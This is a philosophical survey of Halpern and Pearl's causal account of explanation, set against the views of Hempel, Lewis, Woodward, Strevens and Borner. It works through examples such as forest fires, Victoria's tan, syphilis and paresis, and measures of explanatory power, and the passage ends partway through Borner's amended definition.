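Some philosophers would object to treating mathematical explanations as causal. Halpern reports Christopher Pincock's view that mathematics has to enter a genuine mathematical explanation in some special way. Halpern doubts that there is a separate kind of explanation here, and notes that people say a theorem is true "because" of the steps in its proof. This is weak evidence that the steps are causes, since people also use "because" for reasons that are not causes. However, the formal treatment requires only equations that describe how one mathematical fact would vary with another, and a person who is unsure of some of those facts.

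Halpern leaves all other facts of arithmetic out of the model, which largely avoids the question of what else would be true if 4373 were not prime. Marc Lange raises the related problem that accounts based on counterfactuals seem to allow too many explanations. For example, to explain why 123321 is divisible by 37, one could cite the divisibility by 37 of 123284, which is 37 less, or of 123358, which is 37 more. One could also add the two halves of the number, 123 + 321 = 444, and use the rule that 37 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of its three-digit groups.

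Halpern accepts that each of these could be an explanation if the model includes the relevant facts, but argues that most people would not have the neighbouring numbers in mind. If a conversation had just established that 123284 is divisible by 37, citing that fact would be reasonable. This explains why the same answer can help one listener and seem arbitrary to another. It also means that the clauses alone don't distinguish the rule about digits, which applies to every number, from a fact about one neighbouring number. Distinguishing them requires either the right choice of variables or a measure of how good each explanation is.

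## Should an explanation have to be sufficient?

Under the revised definition, "lightning struck" does not explain a fire in wet wood to someone who doesn't know whether anyone dropped a match. Many philosophers would say it does, because the lightning was one of the fire's causes.

The best argument for the stricter view is that the lightning alone doesn't let this person infer the fire. Apart from the fire itself, they know nothing that rules out any of the four contexts. Hearing about the lightning leaves (1,0) and (1,1), and the forest doesn't burn in (1,0). To rule out (1,0), they would have to use the fact that the forest burned, which is what they wanted explained. If they hear about both flames, they can infer the fire without relying on that fact.

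The philosopher D. H. Mellor took a similar position without referring to a listener. As Wesley Salmon describes it, we explain an event that, for all we know, might or might not have happened by showing that it had to happen given other circumstances. The revised definition makes this relative to a person, because the explanation has to bring about the event only in the contexts in K.

One objection is that a speaker need not state a sufficient set of facts, because listeners can fill in what an answer leaves out. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* argues that a listener who hears "because A" learns that A was an actual cause, and so that whatever A needed in order to be a cause was also present. Someone who knows that the wood was wet, and hears that it burned because lightning struck, can infer the match. But this listener still ends up with a sufficient set of facts, and the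 argument for sufficiency was only about what the listener needs to know.

### Hempel's arguments and the flagpole

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, long the leading account of explanation, also requires sufficiency, but of a logical kind. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to know what it takes to answer "why?" rather than only "what?". On Hempel's model, an explanation is a valid argument whose conclusion is the explanandum. Its premises are true statements of particular facts and laws of nature, all of which the argument needs to be valid. Nickel points out that the model is ambitious because it requires such an argument whether one is explaining an event, a law or why an action is right.

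The model counts some arguments as explanations even though they explain nothing. Suppose the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, so that a flagpole and its shadow are equally long. One can deduce that the shadow is 10 metres long from the pole's height of 10 metres, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. One can deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow in the same way. Both arguments fit the model, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

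In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis lists other cases in which facts guarantee an event without causing it. If a beer advertisement could have appeared on my television only through a broadcast that would also have put it on yours, then its appearance on my screen guarantees its appearance on yours. Given a law that nobody who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, a man's taking them guarantees that he will not become pregnant. A preempted cause, like Billy's throw, can also guarantee an effect that something else causes.

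Halpern and Pearl's framework uses interventions to show why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. Someone who thinks the pole could be 5, 10 or 15 metres high can infer its height from a 10-metre shadow. But if someone used a lamp to stretch a 5-metre pole's shadow to 10 metres, the pole would still be 5 metres high, so the shadow fails EX1(b). It also fails EX1(a), because it is not part of a cause of the height in any context.

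Hempel and Halpern therefore mean different things by "sufficient". For Hempel, a fact is sufficient if the explanandum follows logically from it and the laws. Halpern's EX1(b) requires that bringing the fact about would bring about the explanandum. The flagpole is a strong objection to Hempel's requirement, but it gives no reason to drop Halpern's.

### Lewis on causal history

Lewis thinks an explanation must be causal but need not be sufficient. His main thesis is that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which consists of everything the event depends on, directly or through a chain of other events. A bird guidebook's description of a species does not meet this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* says that such an entry is merely descriptive under every account it covers, though the accounts differ on what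 else an explanation needs.

Lewis's example is a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Together these made the crash inevitable, or at least much more likely. Without any one of them, it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each of them had causes too, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless, and the crash's causal history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could state that whole history, so every explanation is partial.

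Lewis counts even very thin information as explanatory. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when a head of state dropped dead, the answer "it was a coincidence" gives no cause, but Lewis still counts it because it rules out a plot.

Hempel compared an incomplete causal statement to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which may help you find the treasure but isn't the treasure itself. Lewis compares explanatory information instead to treasure that a shipwreck has scattered across the sea floor, where every doubloon is worth having and nobody will ever find them all. An explanatory argument of the kind Hempel required gives a set of causes that are jointly sufficient for the event. Lewis sees nothing ideal about stopping there, because the set may leave out earlier causes that the listener cares about and repeat what they already know. He adds that if only complete arguments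 explained anything, our ancestors would have explained very little, since they seldom got the laws quite right.

These objections work better against Hempel than against Halpern and Pearl. On Halpern and Pearl's account, an explanation doesn't have to state laws that the listener already knows, and someone who knows about the match needs to hear only about the lightning. However, K represents what a person knows, not what interests them. An insurer who hears that lightning and a match burned the forest may want to know why anyone was there with matches. The lightning and the match are sufficient for the fire in every context in K, but they leave out the part of the causal history the insurer wanted.

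### Syphilis and paresis

In 1959 Michael Scriven gave an example that seems to show that explanations need not be sufficient. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. According to Scriven, nobody knew of any other relevant factor. It seems right to say that a patient has paresis because he had syphilis, even though the syphilis didn't guarantee it or even make it likely.

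Halpern and Pearl model the example with two endogenous variables, S for syphilis and P for paresis. One exogenous variable determines S. Another, U₂, represents a disposition to paresis, meaning whatever determines whether a person with syphilis develops paresis. The equation is P = min(S, U₂), which has the same form as the equation for the wet forest, with the disposition in place of the match. Because the disposition is exogenous, no explanation can include it.

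| Context (S, U₂) | P | P after S←1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Under the 2005 definition, K contains only contexts in which the patient has paresis. For someone who knows this model, the only such context is (1,1). They can already infer the syphilis and the disposition, so they need no explanation, according to Halpern and Pearl.

Someone who doesn't know how paresis arises may also consider models in which people get it without having had syphilis. For this person, the explanation is the pair (ψ, S = 1), where ψ describes the correct model. This pair satisfies the 2005 version of EX2, because in every case of paresis that fits ψ, the patient has the disposition and syphilis is a cause.

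This agrees with Scriven, but only because under the 2005 definition it doesn't matter whether syphilis would produce paresis in someone without the disposition. The definition also doesn't cover a patient who knows he has had syphilis and wants to know how it relates to his paresis, just as it didn't cover Johansson's friend.

Under the revised definition, if K includes (0,0) or (1,0), syphilis fails EX1(b) and does not explain the paresis. The only explanation left in the model is the trivial one, that the patient has paresis because he has paresis. If K contains only contexts with the disposition, syphilis does explain the paresis, but this explanation is also trivial, since anyone who knows the model can infer the syphilis from the paresis.

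The revised definition doesn't settle Scriven's example by itself, because its clauses don't determine which K is right for someone who has just heard the diagnosis. If K reflects everything they now know, only (1,1) remains and syphilis is an explanation. If K reflects what was possible before the diagnosis, just as K for the fires includes contexts where nothing burned, it will normally include contexts without the disposition, and syphilis is not an explanation.

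A modeller could make the disposition endogenous, and then syphilis and the disposition would together explain the paresis. This explanation seems as empty as the doctor's remark that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". Lewis partly defends that remark because it rules out the hypothesis that opium does nothing and its sellers secretly give customers a real sleeping drug instead. We likewise learn a little from "He had a disposition to paresis", namely that the difference between this patient and most people with syphilis lies in the patient.

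The disagreement may also come from an ambiguity in the question. Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones, which ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. He went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but he would have had the same reason to go to one of the others, so it doesn't answer the contrastive question. Similarly, syphilis can explain why a man has paresis when his healthy brother, who never had syphilis, does not, but it can't explain why he has paresis when most people with syphilis do not. People who think syphilis explains the paresis are probably comparing the man with his brother.

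### Improbable events

Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, so their model of paresis assumes that something determines who gets it. They represent chance only as uncertainty about the context. But some events may not be determined by anything. An atom of radon-222 has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days, so its chance of decaying in the next hour is less than 1%. If it does decay in that hour, no earlier fact guaranteed that it would.

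Salmon held that high probability has no special virtue in an explanation. The radon atom makes this plausible. It is over a hundred times more likely to last the whole hour than to decay within it, but the same facts about its nucleus lie behind both outcomes. If those facts explain the likely outcome, it is hard to see why they wouldn't explain the unlikely one.

Lewis agrees, and objects that Hempel's treatment of probabilistic explanation leaves improbable events with no explanation. He prefers Peter Railton's account, in which an explanation of a chance event has two parts. The first is a valid argument, from laws and particular facts, that the event had a certain chance of happening, which can be very low. The second is a statement that the event happened. Railton therefore still requires sufficient premises, as Hempel does, but they have to guarantee only the event's chance, not the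 event itself.

Lewis also accepts part of what Mellor wanted. He thinks nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than the other, since the causal history would have been the same either way. Nobody can explain why the atom *had* to decay either, because it didn't have to. Lewis thinks a good explanation should present an event as necessary only if it was.

### Davidson on causes and their descriptions

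Donald Davidson's paper *Causal Relations* (1967) suggests another reason to expect sufficiency from explanations but not from causes. For Davidson, causation is a relation between events, and it holds however we describe them. If lightning caused the fire and was also the loudest thing in the valley that night, then the statement "The loudest thing in the valley that night caused the fire" is true, but it explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what the noise was. Whether a statement explains an event depends on how it describes the cause and the effect.

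Davidson applied this to the complaint that striking a match is only part of the cause of its lighting, because the match also had to be dry and have enough oxygen. He replied that only the description of the cause is partial. Adding to the description can bring us closer to being able to deduce the effect from it and the laws.

Kim's *Causes and Events* raises a related problem for Mackie, whose INUS condition makes a cause part of a sufficient condition. Kim objects that Mackie's definitions of necessary and sufficient conditions assume that each event has a single statement saying that it occurred. The death of Socrates was also the death of Xanthippe's husband, but "Socrates died" and "Xanthippe's husband died" have different logical consequences. Kim concludes that necessity and sufficiency apply primarily to properties and kinds of events, and to particular events only through them.

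Halpern and Pearl can't use Davidson's distinction to justify treating causes and explanations differently. They identify events with propositions, so their causal claims, like explanations, depend on how events are described. In their version of Bennett's example, the April rain caused the June fire but did not cause the fire. For Davidson, the June fire and the fire are the same event, so the rain can't have caused one without causing the other.

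### Stability as a matter of degree

Woodward (2006) takes a position between Hempel and Lewis in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*. He calls a causal claim sensitive to the extent that it would stop holding if circumstances were different, and insensitive to the extent that it would still hold.

Woodward takes the idea from Lewis, who illustrated it with a letter of recommendation. Lewis's letter gets someone a job, so the person who would otherwise have got it goes elsewhere. As a result, people meet, marry and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter. But the dependence is fragile. If one child's great-grandfather had spent a little less time in a certain bar, that child would never have been born. Shooting someone at point-blank range, by contrast, would fail to kill them only in very unusual circumstances.

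Woodward gives the most weight to the counterfactual "if the cause occurred, the effect would occur". When both did occur, this is trivially true in the actual circumstances, so what matters is how widely it holds in others. EX1(b) tests the same counterfactual in the contexts in K, but requires it to hold in all of them. A candidate that would bring about φ in 99 of 100 contexts therefore fails, just like one that would do so in only one. Woodward's test is a matter of degree, and it covers circumstances that don't depart too far from the actual ones, regardless of what anyone knows.

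The two tests can give different results. For someone who already knows that a match fell in the wet forest, lightning satisfies EX1(b) and explains the fire. On Woodward's account, the link between the lightning and the fire is still sensitive, because the match might easily not have fallen.

Which changes matter also depends on the subject. Woodward borrows an example from Christopher Jencks where mistreatment lowers the IQ scores of red-haired children. The scores then depend on the genes for red hair, but they would no longer do so if people treated the children better. A mutation that causes an abnormally small cerebral cortex also lowers IQ, and changing how others treat people with the mutation is very unlikely to prevent this. Woodward thinks this difference is why saying that genes cause low IQ sounds misleading for the red-haired children but not for people with the mutation. Psychologists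 have since tested his empirical claim that stability influences causal judgments.

Woodward's explanation of why stability matters also supports the use of K. A murderer can choose between a poison that kills in almost any circumstances and one that kills only in special ones. If the murderer doesn't know whether the special circumstances hold, the first poison may be the better choice, even if the second is more likely to kill when they do. The same reasoning favours explanations that work in every context a person can't rule out, at least when the person wants to use them to bring something about.

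Strevens keeps the sufficiency requirement but looks for degrees elsewhere. In his 2008 book *Depth*, he starts with a set of true facts and laws that entail the event by following the actual causal process. He then removes facts, or states them less precisely, as long as the rest still entails the event. The facts that remain are the ones that made a difference. For Suzy's throw, one can drop the moon's pull on the rock and replace the rock's exact weight with "heavy enough to break the bottle". Billy's throw is not in the starting set, because his rock is not part of the process that broke the bottle. In the wet forest, the lightning and the match both remain.

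Generality, unlike entailment, comes in degrees. The less specific the remaining facts are, the more circumstances they cover. These circumstances don't depend on the listener, so the match belongs in the explanation of the wet forest's fire even for someone who already knew about the match. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* quotes Strevens as saying that a philosopher of explanation should study communicative conventions only as an astronomer might study atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly.

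### Which disagreements are only about the word

Lewis and Halpern can agree on every fact about the person who hears only that lightning struck the wet forest. The lightning was a cause of the fire, and the person has learned something about how it came about, but not enough to conclude that there would be a fire. Whether to call this an explanation is mostly a question about the word, as Lewis says. People will readily call an unsatisfactory answer either a bad explanation or no explanation at all, and he sees no need to choose. Halpern and Pearl describe Lewis's thesis as compatible with their definition.

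Lewis disagrees with Halpern and Pearl about whether an explanation can ever be complete. He thinks we can only have more or less of one. For Halpern and Pearl, K and the explanandum together define a question that can be fully answered. They seem to be right about the wet forest, because once the person knows about both flames, there is a fire in every context the person still considers possible. The insurer's interest in the matches is a reason to ask another question, even though this one has been answered.

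The choice between K and Woodward's range of circumstances is also substantive, because it affects what people should do. Someone who knows about the match and wants to understand this fire only needs to know that lightning struck. A forest warden who wants to know whether lightning is dangerous in wet wood needs to know how stable the link between lightning and fire is, since there may be no match in the next storm.

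The disagreement is deepest over chance events. If nothing guaranteed that the radon atom would decay, then under EX1(b) the decay has no explanation except itself, while Lewis and Salmon think it can still be explained. Applied strictly, the requirement would also prevent doctors from explaining any illness whose causes only make it more likely, even if they knew everything about the patient. A defender could follow Railton and say that syphilis explains why the patient was at risk of paresis, but that nothing explains why he developed it when others with syphilis did not. If paresis really is a matter of chance, Lewis would accept both claims and add only that the syphilis also explains the paresis.

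## Partial explanations and explanatory power

Under both definitions, a single bad context disqualifies an explanation, however unlikely that context is. Halpern and Pearl use another of Gärdenfors's examples to show why this can seem too harsh. Victoria is tanned, and someone wants to know why. She may have gone on holiday to the Canary Islands, where it may or may not have been sunny, and she may have used a tanning salon. "She went to the Canaries" seems a good answer, but it doesn't count as an explanation, because K includes a context in which she went, the sun never came out, and she got her tan at the salon. In that context, the holiday is not a cause of the tan. The full explanation is that she went and it was sunny.

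To measure how close the holiday comes, Halpern and Pearl put a probability, Pr, on the contexts in K. They write K_{X=x,φ} for the largest part of K relative to which X = x explains φ. Under the 2005 definition, this is all of K except the contexts where X = x is true but is not a sufficient cause of φ. X = x is then a *partial explanation* of φ, and its *goodness* is

Pr(K_{X=x,φ} | X = x).

Goodness is the probability that X = x is a cause of φ, given that both are true. A full explanation has goodness 1. (Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, uses "partial explanation" for something else, a cause that accounts for only part of an outcome, such as part of a rise in the murder rate.)

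Goodness takes φ for granted, because φ is true throughout K. For *explanatory power*, Halpern and Pearl go back to the probability Pr⁻ that the person had before learning φ, when they also considered contexts without φ possible. The power of X = x is

Pr⁻(K_{X=x,φ} | X = x).

Gärdenfors measures explanatory power by how much X = x raises the probability of φ, or Pr⁻(φ | X = x) − Pr⁻(φ). Halpern and Pearl use only the first term, since subtracting the same number from every candidate doesn't change their order. Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide Pr⁻(φ | X = x) by Pr⁻(φ). A rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 is about the same size as one from 0.500001 to 0.51, but the first makes φ ten thousand times more likely, while the second makes it only about 2% more likely.

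### Victoria's tan in numbers

Let V = 1 if Victoria went on holiday, S = 1 if it was sunny there, and T = 1 if she used a tanning salon. She is tanned if V = S = 1 or T = 1. Suppose the three variables are independent, and the probability is 0.9 that S = 1 and 0.1 that T = 1. If she went on holiday, there are four possible combinations of S and T.

| Sun | Salon | Probability, given the holiday | Tanned? | Holiday a cause of the tan? |
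|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| No | No | 0.09 | No | No |

(In the second row, the holiday is a cause under the updated definition because we can hold T at 0.)

Gärdenfors's measure, without the subtraction, is the sum of the three rows in which Victoria is tanned, or 0.91. Halpern and Pearl's power leaves out the third row, where she is tanned but not because of the holiday, and is 0.90. Goodness is 0.90/0.91, or about 0.99. It is higher than the power because it excludes the last row. That row is the 9% chance, before anyone saw her, that she would come back pale if she went away, and her tan rules it out.

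In Halpern and Pearl's version, the holiday has a goodness of 0.9, where 0.9 is the probability of sun given that Victoria went away *and* is tanned. Here 0.9 is the ordinary chance of sun, so it is the holiday's explanatory power.

Rival causes also affect the measures differently. If the probability of the salon is 0.5 instead of 0.1, Gärdenfors's conditional probability rises to 0.95, while the holiday's power on Halpern and Pearl's measure stays at 0.90. Gärdenfors's measure with the subtraction falls from 0.65 to 0.36 if the holiday has a prior probability of 0.2. Borner (2023), in *Causal Explanations*, finds this dependence counterintuitive, because an arsonist in the forest explains a fire just as powerfully after we hear that lightning may also have struck. Halpern and Pearl's measure avoids this dependence in Victoria's case.

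Borner also criticises their measures, objecting, for example, that goodness ignores contexts where the explanation is false. Suppose it was sunny in every context where Victoria went away, but not in every other context. The holiday alone and the holiday together with the sun then both have goodness 1, though Borner thinks the holiday alone should score lower. But in this case, anyone told about the holiday can infer that it was sunny. The lower score makes sense only on Borner's own definition of explanation, which requires the listener to already know whatever the answer leaves out.

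The other objection concerns a coin that lands tails 90% of the time. Lena tosses it and it lands heads. Borner calculates that the toss has an explanatory power of 1, which would be absurd for such an unlikely result. However, this calculation includes contexts where the coin lands tails in K_{X=x,φ}. In Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, K contains only contexts where φ is true, so the power is the prior probability of heads given a toss, 0.1. This sets aside EX4, which the toss fails if the coin can't show heads without being tossed. The objection does hold against anyone who applies the formula unchanged to the revised definition, where K may include contexts where φ is false.

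Borner's own measure, which depends only on how strongly the cause tends to produce the effect, also gives 0.1 for the coin. It can account for obstacles to the effect too. If a poison kills with probability 0.9 and an antidote stops it with probability 0.8, then "he died because of the poison, despite the antidote" has an explanatory power of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

### Oxygen and the barometer

A partial explanation can have high goodness and almost no power. If someone knows that there was oxygen in the forest, oxygen cannot explain the fire to them under EX4. But if they think it remotely possible that some other gas kept the fire burning, oxygen is a very good partial explanation, because it caused the fire in nearly every context they consider possible. Its power is still tiny, since learning that a forest contains oxygen is no reason to expect a fire. If the forest burns on one day in a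 thousand, the power of oxygen is about 0.001, while the power of a dropped match in the dry forest is 1.

Gärdenfors's measure also gives oxygen a low score, but it wrongly gives the falling barometer a high one. If it rains on 80% of the days when the barometer falls, the fall scores 0.8 as an explanation of the rain. Its power in Halpern and Pearl's sense is 0, because it is not a cause of the rain in any context. Its goodness is also 0. Eiter and Lukasiewicz require a partial explanation to have a goodness above 0, so by their definition the fall is not even a partial explanation of the rain. They also call goodness "explanatory power", so the term alone doesn't show which probability a writer means.

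### Naming the unknown fault

When the television has sound but no picture, the blank screen has no full explanation, because a broken tube is not a cause of it if a mysterious fault occurs as well. The broken tube is still a good partial explanation. Halpern and Pearl's labels for the contexts don't match their equations, so the figures here come from the equations. Suppose a mysterious fault has a probability of 0.1, whether or not the tube is broken. A broken tube always leaves the screen blank, so Gärdenfors's measure gives 1. With probability 0.9 there is no mysterious fault and the broken tube is a cause, so the partial explanation's goodness and power are both 0.9.

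Once the mysterious fault has its own endogenous variable, the broken tube becomes a full explanation. Its goodness and explanatory power rise to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about the television and no probability has changed.

Victoria's holiday shows the same effect in reverse. If the salon is exogenous, we can't hold it at 0, so the holiday is no longer a cause when she both went to the sunny Canaries and used a salon. The holiday's explanatory power drops from 0.90 to 0.81 and its goodness from 0.99 to 0.89. These figures are therefore useful for comparing explanations within one model, but a score of 0.9 means little to someone who doesn't know which variables the model includes.

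### Grading cause and sufficiency separately

Goodness measures how often a candidate is a cause, but the revised definition also requires it to be sufficient. Halpern therefore grades EX1(a) and EX1(b) separately. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give a partial explanation a pair of scores, (α, β), if

- given that X = x and φ are both true, some conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ with probability at least α;
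- [X←x]φ is true with probability at least β; and
- no smaller part of X = x reaches both figures.

If K contains every combination of holiday, sun and salon, Victoria's holiday reaches 0.99 for α and 0.91 for β, while the holiday and the sun together reach 1 for both. The holiday alone is therefore enough for someone who accepts 0.9 for each, but not for someone who requires 0.95, who also needs to hear about the sun. At 0.9, the third condition excludes the longer explanation because the sun is unnecessary.

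The holiday's β equals Gärdenfors's 0.91, but only because the holiday is independent of the sun and the salon. The two values differ for the barometer, because it rains on 80% of the days when the barometer falls on its own, but forcing the needle down does not change the chance of rain.

β also depends on whether K includes contexts without φ. If K contains only contexts in which Victoria is tanned, the holiday's β is 1, because sending her to the Canaries never takes away a tan she already has.

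Pearl's (2000) *probability of sufficiency* excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. It is the probability that X = x would produce φ in cases where neither is true, written Pr([X←x]φ | X ≠ x, ¬φ). If Victoria stayed at home and is pale, she didn't use a salon, so a holiday would have tanned her only if it was sunny. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 0.90, compared with 0.91 for β.

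The difference matters more when φ is very common. Chockler and Halpern consider a program that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour". Hardly anyone in a typical population has a brain tumour, so almost any fact about a scan usually occurs with "no tumour". A single pixel can therefore score highly on both α and β but poorly explain why there is no tumour. Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both scores to be very close to 1. A good explanation would then have to cover all the most likely tumour sites. The probability of sufficiency would presumably show more directly that the single-pixel explanation is weak, since changing one pixel would seldom turn a "tumour" label into "no tumour".

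### Likely explanations and powerful ones

None of these scores measures how likely the explanation is to be true. The next table adds that probability for Victoria, with the same prior of 0.2 for the holiday.

| Candidate | Probability, given the tan | Power | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was sunny in the Canaries | 0.962 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| She went on holiday | 0.695 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| She went on holiday and it was sunny | 0.687 | 1 | 1 |
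| She used a salon | 0.382 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the candidates by probability puts the sun first, although it has little to do with Victoria unless she went there. Oxygen would come first among explanations of a forest fire for the same reason. *Most probable explanation* methods, the main approach in artificial intelligence when Halpern and Pearl wrote, nevertheless select the state of the world that is most probable given the evidence. *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) objects more generally that this probability alone can't determine how well one fact explains another.

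In Pearl's version, an explanation has to describe the whole state of the world, because a shorter description is always at least as probable as a longer one. The most probable explanation therefore depends on which details the description includes. In an example of Pearl's that Chajewska and Halpern repeat, a patient with a certain symptom is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. If the description also includes which of eight equally likely holidays the patient will take next year if healthy, each combination of good health and a particular holiday has a probability of only 0.1, so the fatal disease becomes the most probable explanation.

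Ignoring how probable an explanation is doesn't work either. Chajewska and Halpern imagine a bag of 100 coins, of which 99 land heads 90% of the time and one lands tails 90% of the time. A coin drawn at random is tossed and lands tails. By Gärdenfors's measure, the tails-biased coin is the better explanation, because it makes tails nine times as likely as a heads-biased coin does. Yet there is still about a 92% chance that the coin was heads-biased. That explanation is probably true, but it makes the result more surprising, and we expect an explanation to make a result less surprising.

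If we divide by Pr⁻(φ), as Chajewska and Halpern do, then by Bayes' rule the product of the two quantities is the probability of the explanation given φ. Multiplying them to strike a compromise therefore brings us back to ranking explanations by how probable they are, and extra detail can never raise an explanation's rank. If part of a lawn is sheltered and rain alone doesn't always wet it, "it rained and was very windy" explains the wet grass better than "it rained", but it can never rank higher by the product.

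Chajewska and Halpern therefore keep the two numbers separate and call one explanation better than another only if it is at least as good on both. This leaves many pairs unranked, including rain alone and rain with wind, and they admit that the ordering is too weak.

I. J. Good proposed a measure in 1968 that does rank every pair, and *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) adapts it. The measure raises the explanation's prior probability to a power γ before multiplying. With γ = 0 the probability has no effect, and with γ = 1 the result is the product again. For Victoria, "holiday and sun" beats "holiday" if γ is below about 0.9. The measure makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose γ.

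Probability can also distinguish between otherwise equal explanations. As Halpern states the clauses, both answers to why 4373 is the sum of two squares fully satisfy EX1(a) and EX1(b). He gives a rough argument that the answer from Fermat's theorem is more likely for someone who hasn't done the calculation, because about one in eight numbers of that size is prime, while only one number equals 62² + 23². This argument may suit someone guessing which answer will turn out to be true, but it doesn't help once they have checked both.

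Chajewska and Halpern make a similar point about medicine. If two diseases are equally likely to cause a symptom, a patient who has to guess between them should prefer the common one. But if a trusted doctor diagnoses the rare one, its rarity no longer counts against it. The trade-off is therefore mainly a problem for people who have to work out an explanation themselves. Halpern and Pearl say there is no obvious way to resolve the trade-off.

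## Counterexamples and rival definitions

Scoring explanations helps only if the definition picks the right candidates, and Borner argues that the revised definition picks some wrong ones. The argument comes from the article *Halpern and Pearl's Definition of Explanation Amended*, which became the first chapter of the 2023 dissertation. It targets the clauses in Halpern's 2016 book, not the 2005 definition of explanation, although Borner takes "actual cause" in EX1(a) from the updated definition of cause. Using the modified definition instead gives the same verdicts in all three cases below, because EX1(a) requires only part of a cause.

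Borner judges the clauses by a rule that seems to express what Halpern and Pearl wanted. Under this rule, one explains φ to someone by finding facts that the person believes would be a sufficient cause of φ if they were true, and then leaving out whatever the person already believes.

### Three cases against the revised definition

In one forest, lightning can start a fire by itself. An arsonist's match can too, but only if the arsonist also spills benzine (B = 1):

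FF = max(L, min(MD, B))

Someone knows that lightning struck (L), and that the arsonist would never drop a match (MD) without spilling benzine (B). K therefore contains three contexts (L, MD, B): (1,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,0,0). Under the revised definition, the match alone is a nontrivial explanation of the fire. It is part of a cause in (1,1,1), the only context where it is dropped, and after MD←1 the forest burns in all three. The match and the benzine together fail EX2, because the match satisfies EX1 without the benzine. This result seems wrong to Borner, because a match without benzine starts no fire in this forest and the person doesn't yet know whether benzine was spilled.

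Borner rejects the possible defence that the person can infer the benzine from the match. Borner replies that people don't see everything that follows from their beliefs, and that the definition doesn't consistently let explanations omit what the person can infer. If we add (0,1,1) and (0,0,0) to K, the person no longer knows about the lightning. They can still infer the benzine from the match, but the match now fails EX1(b) in (0,0,0), so it doesn't count as an explanation.

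This objection succeeds. If lightning strikes in every context in K, the forest burns with or without the match, so the match satisfies EX1(b) even though it contributes nothing. The same gap in the definition made the match count as a nontrivial explanation of the fire in the disjunctive case for someone who already knew about the lightning.

The next case gives dryness its own variable, D. The fire needs a dry forest and one flame:

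FF = min(D, max(L, MD))

The person knows that the forest was dry and that either lightning or a match started the fire, but not which. The contexts (L, MD, D) in K are (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). "The forest was dry" satisfies EX1 to EX3, so it counts as an explanation, and EX2 then rules out "the forest was dry and a match fell". Borner objects that the person doesn't learn what started the fire from the dryness. This is the weakest of the three cases because the definition classifies the dryness as trivial and, as Borner notes, also accepts the match alone and the lightning alone. Both are nontrivial, and the person would learn what started the fire from either.

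In the last case, Suzy and Billy never miss when sober and always miss when drunk. Let SO = 1 if Suzy is sober and BO = 1 if Billy is:

SH = min(SO, ST)  
BH = min(BO, BT, 1 − SH)  
BS = max(SH, BH)

K contains five contexts. Billy is sober in all of them, and the bottle always breaks.

| Context | Suzy sober | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Whose rock breaks the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suzy's |
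| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Billy's |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Suzy's |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Billy's |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Billy's |

"Suzy and Billy both threw" is a nontrivial explanation under the revised definition. Suzy's throw is a cause in context 1 and Billy's is a cause in context 2, and the bottle breaks in all five contexts if both throw. Neither throw alone satisfies EX1(a). Borner objects that whether context 1 or context 2 is actual, one throw had nothing to do with the breaking, and the listener can't tell which.

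Halpern and Pass accept this kind of verdict, since their own example with uncertain arrival times has the same structure. The verdict is harder to accept given the other explanations that the clauses allow. McAreavey and Liu count eleven explanations of the broken bottle in Borner's example. Ten of them are nontrivial, including the explanation that Suzy threw and Billy was sober.

Borner also thinks the definition leaves out a good answer. "Billy was sober and threw" fails EX1(a) because it is true in context 1, where Suzy's rock hit the bottle first. But it may be what caused the bottle to break, and for Borner that is enough to make it a *potential* explanation.

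### Strong actual causes and the amended definition

Borner's remedy starts with a stricter kind of cause. Call a path of variables from X to φ *active* if the actual value of each variable on it is an actual cause of the next one's value. Then X = x is a *strong actual cause* of φ in context u if

- SAC1. X = x and φ are both true in u;
- SAC2. X = x satisfies AC2 of the updated definition;
- SAC3. [X←x, V←v]φ is true in u for every setting v of V, where V contains all the variables that are not on an active path from X to φ; and
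- SAC4. no smaller part of X = x satisfies the first three conditions.

SAC3 resembles AC2(c), the clause Halpern and Pearl add to define strong causes, except that in SAC3 the active paths determine which variables to vary. In the wet forest, neither flame alone satisfies SAC3, because setting the other to 0 prevents the fire. So only the two flames together are a strong actual cause.

X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if there is a set of facts S = s, containing X = x and possibly others, such that

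- E1. S = s is a strong actual cause of φ in at least one context in K; and
- E2. any facts in S = s that X = x leaves out are true in every context in K.

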